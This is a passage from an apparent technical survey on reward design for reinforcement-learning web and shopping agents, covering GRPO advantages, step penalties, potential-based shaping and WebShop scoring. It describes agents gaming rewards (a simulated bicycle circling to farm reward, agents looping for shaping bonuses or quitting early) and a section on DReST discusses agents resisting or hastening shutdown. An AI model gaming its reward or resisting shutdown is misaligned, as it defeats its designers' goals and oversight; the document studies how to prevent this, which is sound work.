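The cause is again an end state worth zero. An agent loses all later reward when its episode ends, which makes the termination itself a penalty. Pronovost and colleagues found that this penalty dominated the rest of the objective, so they record an intervention as a truncation. If $e$ is 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, the target changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$, so the penalty for an intervention is the one the designer chose.

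The test covers a single environment, but the same arithmetic applies to any method that bootstraps. If a person closes a web agent's browser halfway through a task, the episode should therefore count as truncated, with an explicit penalty if the agent was doing something wrong.

Truncation doesn't replace the experience the agent missed. When Pronovost and colleagues added mistaken stops at a rate that would interrupt 99% of normal-length attempts, the success rate fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

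### When GRPO ignores a change in reward

Some changes to the reward have no effect on GRPO, which does not bootstrap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in an appendix to *Shop-R1*. They trained a language model to predict a human shopper's next action and had to decide whether a failure should earn zero or a negative reward.

Their proof replaces every reward $r_i$ in a group with $r_i' = \alpha r_i + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is positive. If the old mean was $\mu$ and the old standard deviation $\sigma$, the new ones are $\alpha\mu + \beta$ and $\alpha\sigma$. The new advantage is therefore

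$$A_i' = \frac{(\alpha r_i + \beta) - (\alpha\mu + \beta)}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i$$

For example, if the reward for each failure in the group {1, 0, 0, 0} changes from 0 to −1, the mean falls from 0.25 to −0.5 and the standard deviation doubles from 0.433 to 0.866. The advantages stay the same, at 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice makes no difference as long as the ranking of the rewards stays the same, but the proof also requires the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to apply to every attempt in the group. Changing the rewards from {1, 0.1, 0, 0} to {1, 0.5, 0, 0} preserves the ranking but raises the second attempt's advantage from −0.42 to +0.30.

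Penalizing only some failures breaks the condition. Suppose the right purchase earns 1, a wrong purchase loses 1 and quitting earns 0. A group with one right purchase, one quit and two wrong purchases has the rewards {1, 0, −1, −1}. Adding 1 to each and halving the result gives {1, 0.5, 0, 0}. According to the proof, GRPO treats the two sets identically. Penalizing only wrong purchases therefore has the same effect as giving half the full reward for quitting, and GRPO reinforces the quit even though another attempt in the group succeeded.

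A fixed penalty per step can favor quitting early in a task with many steps. A penalty of 0.01 per step subtracts 0.02 from the total reward of an agent that quits after two steps and 0.15 from that of one that keeps trying for fifteen. By contrast, Shop-R1 scores one predicted action at a time, so adding a constant changes every output's reward by the same amount.

If all four attempts in a group fail, after 2, 10, 15 and 15 steps, their rewards are −0.02, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.15, and their advantages are 1.60, 0.09, −0.85 and −0.85. The attempt that quits after 2 steps gets the highest advantage. Reducing the step cost, even to 0.0001, doesn't help. The rewards differ only because of the step cost, so a smaller cost scales them all down by the same factor, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

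If the ten-step attempt succeeds, the advantage of the attempt that quit early falls to −0.38 with a step penalty of 0.01. That is still higher than the −0.67 for each attempt that continued and failed.

If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the size of the step penalty matters again. In the group without a success, the rollout that quits would have an advantage of 0.085 with a penalty of 0.01, and 0.00085 with a penalty of 0.0001. It would still have the highest advantage in the group, but GRPO would reinforce it only weakly.

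### Charge only successes for their length

A designer who wants a fast agent can avoid rewarding it for quitting early by penalizing length only in successful attempts. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by discounting the reward for a correct answer. A later success gets slightly less reward than an earlier one, and a failure gets zero however long it took. If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are zero, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the fastest failure. Language models trained this way gave substantially shorter answers to mathematics problems and were just as accurate.

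The paper also notes that a small step penalty is equivalent to discounting when the agent is rewarded only for success. This equivalence applies to the best policy, but not to GRPO's comparisons within a group, where a step penalty reinforces the fastest failure and discounting does not.

Penalizing steps in successful attempts can still discourage a correct attempt. Suppose four attempts succeed after 5, 5, 5 and 15 steps, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85, and the longest attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. If the agent used the extra steps to check the product's details, training discourages that checking.

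*SmartThinker* (2026) prevents this by setting the length term to zero for failures and scaling it in each group so that no correct attempt gets a negative advantage. This weakens the pressure to be brief, because the length term has to shrink as failures become rarer and vanish when every attempt succeeds, even though the agent could most safely learn to be quicker in those groups.

Discounting has a similar drawback when an agent earns rewards along the way. *ProCredit* (2026) describes it as a length tax, because a turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn. In its experiments, discounting shortened the agents' attempts at all three levels of difficulty. A second look at the product page causes the same delay as a pointless click, so it has to raise the chance of success by enough to outweigh that delay.

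Designers who train legged robots sometimes use a cruder method. They add up the bonuses and penalties for a step and replace a negative total with zero. A robot that earns 0.5 for moving forward and loses 0.8 for jerky movements then gets 0 instead of −0.3, so it no longer gains by falling over to end the penalties.

However, clipping turns totals of −0.3 and −3 both into zero, so the robot has no reason to reduce its penalties until they are nearly as small as its bonuses. Clipped rewards are never negative, which favors survival. For a web agent whose only step reward is a penalty, clipping each step would remove the penalty.

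### Rewards that are indifferent to length

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) proposes that agents should have no preference between episode lengths, because advanced agents might resist shutdown. An agent that prefers longer episodes has a reason to keep itself running, while one that prefers shorter episodes might hasten its own shutdown, for instance by behaving badly on purpose.

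Their reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small grid several times and collects coins. Each round ends after a set number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the ending. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a round of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of long rounds, since an agent that collects everything within reach earns the same at any length. The first factor lowers the reward for repeating a length. With two lengths and $\lambda$ at 0.9, this factor in the second round is 0.95 if the agent repeats the first round's length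 and 1.05 if it switches.

The agent can't alternate between lengths because the designers prevent it from seeing or remembering earlier rounds, so it can only choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected return over two or more rounds chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested DReST on grids unseen in training. They measured neutrality, which is 1 when the agent splits its choices evenly between two episode lengths, and usefulness, the share of available coins it collects at the length it chose. Two neural-network agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with an ordinary coin reward, perhaps because acting at random reduced overfitting. A language model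 answering multiple-choice questions about such grids scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that neutral agents lack one source of shutdown resistance, the preference for longer histories. Thornley and colleagues argue that a deployed agent would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In their theory, a neutral agent facing uncertain outcomes would never give anything up to make its life longer or shorter. The experiments so far involve only small grids and descriptions of them.

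Under DReST, a web agent gets no extra credit for choosing a longer episode in which it can get more done. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the short episode offers a coin worth 2 and the long episode a coin worth 4. An agent that takes the smaller coin half the time still gets the maximum usefulness score. If a designer applied the same reward to a shopping task, where the short episode is a hasty purchase and the long one is a careful search, the best policy would make the hasty purchase half the time.

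## Reward progress without changing which policy is best

A reward that is neutral about episode length doesn't teach an agent how to find the right product. Designers who want to guide a weak agent often add bonuses for progress, such as 0.3 points for opening the page of a suitable product. If the agent can earn the same bonus more than once, it may score higher by repeatedly collecting the bonus than by finishing the task.

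### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task. The agent observed the bicycle's lean and the position of the handlebars, and it chose how hard to turn them and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

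Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell, illustrates the problem with a row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step forward earns an extra 3, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1. The agent can always raise its return by going back and forth once more before it finishes.

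A shopping agent could do the same. Suppose it earns 0.3 each time it opens a suitable product page, has 15 steps, and spends the first one searching. By alternating between the page and the list of results, it can open the page seven times and earn 2.1, which is more than the 1 point it would earn for buying the right product.

Giving each bonus only once stops the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses can still change which behavior the reward favors. With three one-time bonuses of 0.3, an agent that collects them all and then makes a poor purchase worth 0.2 earns 1.1, while an agent that finds the right product by a shorter route and misses the bonuses earns only 1.

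### Pay for the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give every state a score, called its *potential*, and to pay the agent for changes in that score. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, then moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that a policy is best under the original reward plus $F$ exactly when it is best under the original reward alone. In Klassen's row of states, each step forward raises the potential by 3 and each step back lowers it by 3. A step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

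The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps, discounting each one as the return does:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For each state between the first and the last, the step that enters it at time $t$ adds $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$, and the step that leaves it subtracts the same amount. These terms cancel (the sum telescopes), so only the first and last potentials remain. If the end state has a potential of zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions can't affect that number, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount.

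The same argument works from any later state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. With shaping, it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so the ranking of actions in each state stays the same. Klassen points out that this identity holds for every policy, so nearly best policies remain nearly best.

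*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, contrary to a common misreading, individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. The theorem guarantees only that an agent can't raise its total shaping reward by looping, because that total reduces to the same boundary term for every policy. The paper also gives the converse for tasks that continue forever. If a designer knows nothing about the environment or its rewards, this is the only form of extra reward for transitions between states that is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. In tasks that end, adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best, as the EarlyTerm tasks showed.

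According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the potential is bounded, the end state has a potential of zero, and the shaping term uses the same discount as the return. Klassen adds that in undiscounted tasks, every policy must eventually reach an end state. The potential can depend on the history as well as the current state, which suits a web agent whose screen doesn't show what it has already tried.

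A mismatch between the discount in the shaping reward and the discount in the return is easy to overlook. Suppose the return uses a $\gamma$ of 0.99, but the designer sets the shaping reward to $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with no discount. An agent on a page with a potential of 0.6 loses 0.6 when the episode ends. Each step of delay shrinks that loss by 1%, or about 0.006, so the agent gains by idling on a good page. With the correct formula, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, an idle step earns 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006, which cancels the gain.

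### A shopping task with potentials

Suppose the search page has a potential of 0, a list of results that includes the right product has 0.3, that product's page has 0.6, and the page with the right size and color selected has 0.9. The end state has a potential of 0, the right purchase earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting.

| Step | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
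| Search and find the right product | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Open its page | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Select the right size and color | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Buy | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Whole episode | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that quits on the product page has collected 0.6 but loses it on the last step, so its return is 0. An agent that quits on the search page also gets 0, so making progress before quitting gives no higher return than quitting immediately.

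The loss of 0.6 applies to every ending from the product page, not only to quitting. Suppose buying the product in the wrong size earns a reward of 0.5. Counting from the product page, quitting is worth 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, buying the wrong size is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and selecting the right options before buying is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Subtracting 0.6 from all three leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

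Shaping lowers the payoffs for stopping, failing and succeeding by the same amount. The break-even success rate depends only on the differences between these payoffs, so it doesn't change. If step penalties are so high that even a skilled agent does worse by trying than by stopping, no choice of potentials will make it worthwhile to start, and the designer has to change the reward itself.

Shaping can help an agent that fails only because it rarely finds the reward. If the agent has an even chance of choosing correctly at each of eight steps, a sparse reward for getting all eight right gives it a signal in an average of one attempt out of 256. A potential that rises with each correct step gives it a signal after the first step in half of its attempts. Shaping can likewise teach a shopping agent which searches help it find the right product, as long as the agent still searches often enough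 to learn from them, but it doesn't lower the success rate the agent needs for searching to earn more reward than a hasty purchase.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with an unshaped agent whose initial values include the potentials. For several standard algorithms that learn a value for each action, the two agents make the same updates throughout learning. Shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with a better guess about which states are promising. Murphy notes that the proof covers the tabular case, in which the algorithm stores a separate value for each state, so it doesn't carry over directly to a neural network.

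The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. Klassen explains that this choice would make every shaped state value zero, which would make learning easy. Designers don't know these values, but rough estimates can be useful. Ng, Harada and Russell tested potentials on a grid where each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a second grid, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential rose with each flag. Someone designing a web task could similarly raise the potential with each completed part.

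The guarantee holds even when the potential is badly chosen, although a bad potential may slow learning. If a wrong product's page has a potential of 0.9, the agent gets a large reward for opening it and may spend much of its training going there. It loses the 0.9 when it leaves or buys, so the best policy stays the same. This matters when a language model writes the reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) observes that two well-known systems of this kind, Text2Reward and Eureka, produce rewards that aren't based on potentials and can change the best policy when the model misjudges the task. The paper proposes using the language model's judgment as a potential instead.

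### The end state must score zero

Grześ (2017) argues in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that Ng, Harada and Russell did not settle what potential a goal state should have. They left the shaping reward undefined for steps taken from a goal state, since the agent takes none, but the goal's potential still enters the reward for the step that reaches it. In the telescoped sum, this potential appears as $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which the agent's actions can affect because they determine where and when the episode ends.

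Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. An agent one step from both should choose the second. With shaping, the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the wrong one whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first is worth 990 and the second 109.9.

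Web agents are exposed to this error because a "stop" action usually leaves the same page on the screen. If the program calculates the potential from the screen, the end state gets the potential of the last page. In the shopping task, quitting on the product page then earns 0.6 instead of 0. The right purchase earns 1.9. Suppose that an agent that carries on and fails ends up back at the list of results, where it keeps 0.3. The break-even success rate for carrying on is now

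$$p^* = \frac{0.6 - 0.3}{1.9 - 0.3} \approx 19\%$$

The break-even chance of success was zero under the original reward, because quitting and failing both earned nothing. With the progress reward, an agent with a 15% chance of success would earn 0.54 on average by continuing and 0.6 by quitting, so early termination is the better choice.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the final step to zero, but found that this doesn't solve the problem. Without discounting, a zero shaping reward on that step gives the end state the same potential as the state before it, which is the error in the shopping example. The final step has to subtract the shaping reward the agent has collected.

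Giving all end states the same nonzero potential is harmless when there is no discounting, since it adds the same constant to every episode. Klassen's row of states is an example, with a potential of 9 at its only goal. With discounting, the amount added depends on the episode's length. If every end state has a potential of 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a 3-step episode gains 0.87 and a 15-step episode gains 0.77, so the shaping favors quick endings.

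Grześ applies the zero rule to any state where an episode stops, including at a time limit, but the same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. This rule is right for an algorithm that counts no reward after the cutoff. An algorithm that bootstraps at a training time limit should keep the ordinary potential there, because its estimate of the state's shaped value is already lower by $\Phi(s)$. Setting the potential to zero would subtract $\Phi(s)$ twice.

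### Why basic GRPO gains nothing

All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same prompt, so with no discounting and a zero potential at the end, the shaping rewards in each attempt sum to the same constant, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Suppose four attempts at the shopping task reach potentials of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 before the agent quits. Their shaped returns are all zero, and so are their advantages. GRPO gets no more training signal from this group than it would without shaping, even though the first attempt came within one click of the right purchase.

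A nonzero starting potential makes no difference, because GRPO's advantages stay the same when every return in a group shifts by the same amount.

Individual step rewards can't help either, because basic GRPO adds them up before it compares attempts and gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that 39.6% of the actions in successful WebShop attempts by a small model trained with GRPO were invalid according to a reference built from known solutions. GRPO reinforced these invalid actions along with the useful ones.

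Leaving the end state at the last page's potential would give the group a signal. The four failed attempts would have returns of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, with advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. But the shaping would then give partial credit for where the agent stopped, and the guarantee that the best policy stays the same would no longer apply. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of this type to train reasoning models. It assigns a potential to each stage of a chain of reasoning, with zero for the question. Under GRPO, the sum reduces to a bonus for the quality of the final response. Two responses with equally correct answers can then earn different rewards. The designer may want this, but it changes the objective.

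Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can use the shaping rewards. Suppose an algorithm estimates each action's advantage as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one. At the start of training, all the value estimates are zero, so each action's advantage equals its reward. This is 0.3 for a good search, −0.3 for going back from the product page to the results, and −0.6 for quitting on the product page. With the sparse reward, all three advantages would be zero.

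This early pressure against quitting fades as the value estimates improve. If the agent always fails from the product page, the page's shaped value settles at −0.6, and quitting there has an advantage of −0.6 − (−0.6) = 0. The agent needs to find something better than quitting before then.

Yang and colleagues found that nearly all reinforcement learning methods for language models learn from complete returns and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. Adding a potential to a typical training program may therefore have no effect unless the designer also changes how the program assigns credit.

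### Potential-based rewards for language-model agents

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that answer questions with a search tool. A turn consists of some reasoning and a tool call. After each turn, a second model, the teacher, estimates how likely the correct answer is given what the agent has found so far. The potential is the logarithm of that likelihood, and the agent receives the increase as reward. If a search raises the likelihood from 1% to 10%, the logarithm rises by 2.3. A repeated search that leaves the likelihood unchanged earns nothing.

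On seven question-answering benchmarks, Xie and colleagues found that the method consistently outperformed GRPO and PPO, a common algorithm that learns a value function. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average exact-match score was 11.8% higher than with PPO, and a score that gives credit for partial matches was 13.6% higher. Training was also substantially more stable. Because these scores measure only the accuracy of answers, the gains could come from better searching or from stopping early less often. The method needs the correct answer during training, which a designer may not have for an open-ended web task.

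*TACO* (2026) rewards tool use in a similar way. The reward for a tool call is the correctness of an answer given after the call minus that of an answer given before it, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets 1 and the reverse gets -1. This has the form of a potential difference with no discounting. But *TACO* compares these rewards across a group using GRPO's normalization, and the correctness of the answers only approximates the value of a state. The paper therefore uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward and does not claim that its training method preserves the best policy.

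*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It proves the theorem for undiscounted episodes, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the quality of the final result, so they are not evidence that shaping works.

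## Decide what each ending pays

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the differences in reward between endings, so if an agent stops early because a poor ending is rewarded too highly, the designer has to change the rewards for the endings themselves. In a shopping task, the main decision is how much reward to give for a product that is only partly right.

### How WebShop scores a purchase

Yao and colleagues collected WebShop's products from five Amazon categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. A crowd worker wrote each instruction by looking at one product and describing it as a request to a shopping assistant. The store's search engine shows at most 50 results, ten to a page. When the query is the instruction itself, the intended product appears on the first page nearly a third of the time, but more than half the time it isn't on any of the five pages. An agent therefore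 often has to reword its search to find the product.

The agent earns nothing until it buys. The purchase then earns

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + m_{\text{price}}}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

The instruction lists $n_{\text{att}}$ attributes and $n_{\text{opt}}$ options, and the purchase matches $m_{\text{att}}$ and $m_{\text{opt}}$ of them. Attributes are hidden properties, such as "waterproof", and options are choices the agent has to click, such as color or size. $m_{\text{price}}$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and it lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Without it, plant-based meat could score well on a request for butter, because both can be cruelty-free and non-GMO.

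One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. It contains two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the color) and a price limit, so the reward's denominator is 4. Suppose the agent buys a waterproof sneaker with a hard sole for $70 without choosing a color. The purchase matches one attribute and the price, so the agent earns 1 × (1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. It would have earned 0.75 if it had clicked the right color first. A product of the wrong type with the same two matches might earn 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

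Yao and colleagues report each agent's *score*, which is the average reward times 100, and its *success rate*, which is the share of episodes that earn the full reward of 1. A fixed rule that uses the exact instruction as its search query and buys the first result, without choosing any options, scored 45.6 with a success rate of 9.6%. An agent can therefore earn nearly half of the available reward without reading any product pages.

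### What reinforcement learning did in 2022

Yao and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate 1,012 human demonstrations. One language model learned to write search queries and another to choose what to click. They then trained the second model further with reinforcement learning, while the first supplied ten queries for it to choose from.

| 2022 results | Score | Success rate | Pages per episode | Option score |
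|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% | – | – |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 9.4 | 45.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 11.3 | 73.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score slightly and halved the length of an episode. (The paper's text gives the new average as 4.8 pages, but its table gives 4.5.) The agent searched less and looked at fewer products. Its scores for attributes, type and price rose, but it chose the right options less often. This agent made the three-action purchase of blackout shades that earned a reward of 0.2. It also earned 0.25 for buying a pillow cover in three actions, where a person took 17 actions and earned the full reward. It chose no options for either product.

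The drop in success rate is too small to mean much, because the imitation agent's rate varied by about 2.4 points between training runs. The shorter episodes and the lower option score are better evidence of haste. Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran both agents on the real Amazon site, where neither had trained. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 61.5 to 65.9 over 100 instructions, while the success rate went from 27% to 25%.

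The agents could have gained by looking longer. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that could see the hidden reward and tried every result and every option for a given query. With the imitation agent's queries, it succeeded 57.6% of the time. So in over half of the tasks, a single search had already turned up a perfect purchase, and the agent mostly failed to recognize it. This suggests that the agent lacked skill, since the careful purchase was available and would have earned a higher reward. However, the program needed over a hundred steps per episode, which few training setups would allow.

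The automatic reward also understates the value of care. When the researchers re-scored purchases by hand, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9 for expert shoppers, but only from 74.9 to 76.3 for ordinary workers. The program had missed synonyms, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". Hand scoring about doubled the experts' lead, from 6.6 points to 13.6.

Some people rushed too. One worker bought a wall lamp after four actions and scored 0.33. The researchers paid workers a flat 70 cents for each completed shopping trip, so a hasty purchase paid as much as a careful one.

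### WebShop agents in 2026

Agents now succeed far more often. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 80.2% and 82.6% for language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and *TSBPO* (2026) reports 81.1% over 3,000 episodes. Training on the task matters more than model size. According to *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the much larger Qwen3.5-397B succeeds only 17.2% of the time when prompted without such training.

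These rates are hard to compare with those from 2022, or with each other. *TSBPO* used a catalog of 1,000 products instead of 1.18 million. Du and colleagues report a success rate of 56.8% for ordinary GRPO with the smaller model, while *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 71.4% for the same combination.

Many recent experiments also no longer reward partly suitable purchases. Du and colleagues define the reward as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and *Back to the Definition* (2026) uses 10 and 0. *VH-GPO* (2026) still reports the partial-credit score to measure performance but doesn't use it as a positive reward in training. The higher success rates don't show how much this change helped, because the agents also start from stronger models and use newer credit-assignment methods.

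### When it pays to keep searching

Suppose an agent has found a product worth 0.5 and could buy it now. If it searches on, it finds a perfect product with probability $q$. With probability $e$ it runs out of steps and earns nothing. Otherwise, it goes back and buys the first product. Searching on is worth

$$V = q + 0.5\,(1 - q - e) = 0.5 + 0.5\,(q - e)$$

so it pays only if the chance of a perfect find is greater than the chance of running out of steps. With $q$ at 10% and $e$ at 20%, for example, searching is worth 0.45 and the agent should buy.

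If the product in hand is worth $b$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{q}{e} > \frac{b}{1-b}$$

An agent that has found a product worth 0.2 gains by searching further if a perfect find is more than a quarter as likely as running out of steps. If the product is worth 0.75, a perfect find has to be more than three times as likely. Generous partial credit therefore makes an agent settle for a promising product instead of looking for a perfect one.

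The chance of running out of steps can be large. In a trial for *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a Llama model hit a 15-step limit in 80% of its WebShop episodes. If an agent faced that same risk by continuing to search after finding a first product, at most 20% of its searches could end in a perfect purchase, so it should buy anything worth more than 0.2. After the researchers raised the limit to 25 steps, the model succeeded in 22% of 60 trial episodes.

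A designer can therefore make searching worthwhile without changing the reward, either by allowing more steps or by adding a step counter to the agent's observations. As $e$ approaches zero, almost any chance of a perfect find justifies another search.

The designer can also lower $b$. Reducing a product's reward from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, would lower the required ratio of $q$ to $e$ from 1 to 1/9. With GRPO this helps less than the change in ratio implies, because a single hasty purchase among failures gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.1 or 0.5.

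### Add the matches or multiply them

*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of rewarding an agent for a purchase. Its Chinese shopping environment has 1.3 million products from Taobao, a large online marketplace, though the experiments use a catalog of about 24,000. Each of the smallest product categories holds about 120 similar items, so the first plausible result is seldom the right one. In some tasks the agent receives the whole request at once, and in others it has to question a simulated customer played by a language model. Each kind of task also has a version with a customer profile that the agent should take into account.

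The additive reward follows WebShop's formula. The multiplicative reward instead multiplies the shares of matched attributes and options:

$$r = r_{\text{cat}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}}}{n_{\text{att}}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{opt}}}{n_{\text{opt}}} \cdot m_{\text{price}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cat}}$ measures how well the product's category matches. For the sneaker request, and a product of the right type, the two formulas give these rewards:

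| Purchase | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 |
| One of two attributes missing | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both attributes right, wrong color | 0.75 | 0 |
| Everything right except the price | 0.75 | 0 |
| One attribute missing and no color chosen | 0.5 | 0 |

If everything else is right, choosing the right color adds 0.25 under the additive reward and 1 under the multiplicative one. This difference matters because options such as color were the part of the task the 2022 agent neglected.

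The difference can be even larger under GRPO. Suppose one attempt in a group makes a perfect purchase, two buy the sneakers in the wrong color, and one is still searching when its steps run out. The additive rewards are {1, 0.75, 0.75, 0}, with advantages of 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67, so GRPO reinforces both wrong-color purchases along with the perfect one and discourages only the unfinished search. The multiplicative rewards are {1, 0, 0, 0}, so GRPO reinforces only the perfect purchase and discourages the other three equally.

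Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using GRPO with each reward. They also tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 6,000 successful attempts by GPT-4.1, followed by GRPO with the multiplicative reward. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent bought a product that met every requirement.

| Task | Before training | Additive | Multiplicative | SFT, then multiplicative |
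|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 38.9% |
| Whole request, with profile | 17.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 57.3% |
| Conversation | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| Conversation, with profile | 13.6% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 34.4% |

The multiplicative reward did better by 2 to 5 points in three settings and made no real difference in the fourth. Each setting has only one figure, so the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. The option score improved in every setting, but by at most 4.9 points.

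In all four settings, the agents trained on the multiplicative reward also earned more additive reward than the agents trained on the additive reward itself. When given the whole request at once, they scored 62.5, compared with 59.3. Better purchases earned more additive reward, so careless purchases were not the best policy under it, but its partial credit seems to have made the better purchases harder to learn.

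### The cost of a stricter reward

A stricter reward gives a weak agent less to learn from. Suppose an agent meets each of the four requirements for the sneakers half the time, independently of the others. The additive reward would be positive for 94% of its purchases. The multiplicative reward, which requires the right color, the right price and at least one correct attribute, would be positive for 19%. A reward for perfect purchases alone would be positive for 6%. If the agent made attempts in groups of four, 44% of the groups would contain no positive reward under the multiplicative formula, and 77% would contain none if only perfect purchases were rewarded.

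*Repairs for Whom?* reports this problem in its search for ways to correct failed attempts. In a test on 30 instructions, only 7% of attempts reached the full reward, so the paper used the partial-credit reward as its main measure and success as a secondary one.

A strict reward is hard to learn from when the model rarely succeeds, as ShopSimulator's conversation task shows. The untrained model succeeded in only 6.5% of these tasks. GRPO with the strict, multiplicative reward raised this to 22.3%, while imitating GPT-4.1's successes without any reinforcement learning raised it to 29.3%. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning with the strict reward did best, at 35.5%, because the demonstrations helped the model succeed often enough for that reward to be informative.

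Agents mostly kept buying under the strict reward, although it could also have led them to stop, since a poor purchase now earns no more than none. When the agent received the whole request at once, it bought something in 94% of tasks under the multiplicative reward and 92% under the additive one. The agent with the highest success rate, 57.3%, bought something in only 83% of its tasks, but about 69% of its purchases were exactly right, compared with 39% for the agent trained on the same tasks and reward without demonstrations. For a customer who would have to return the wrong product, this accuracy is an improvement even apart from the higher success rate.

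### When an agent should give up

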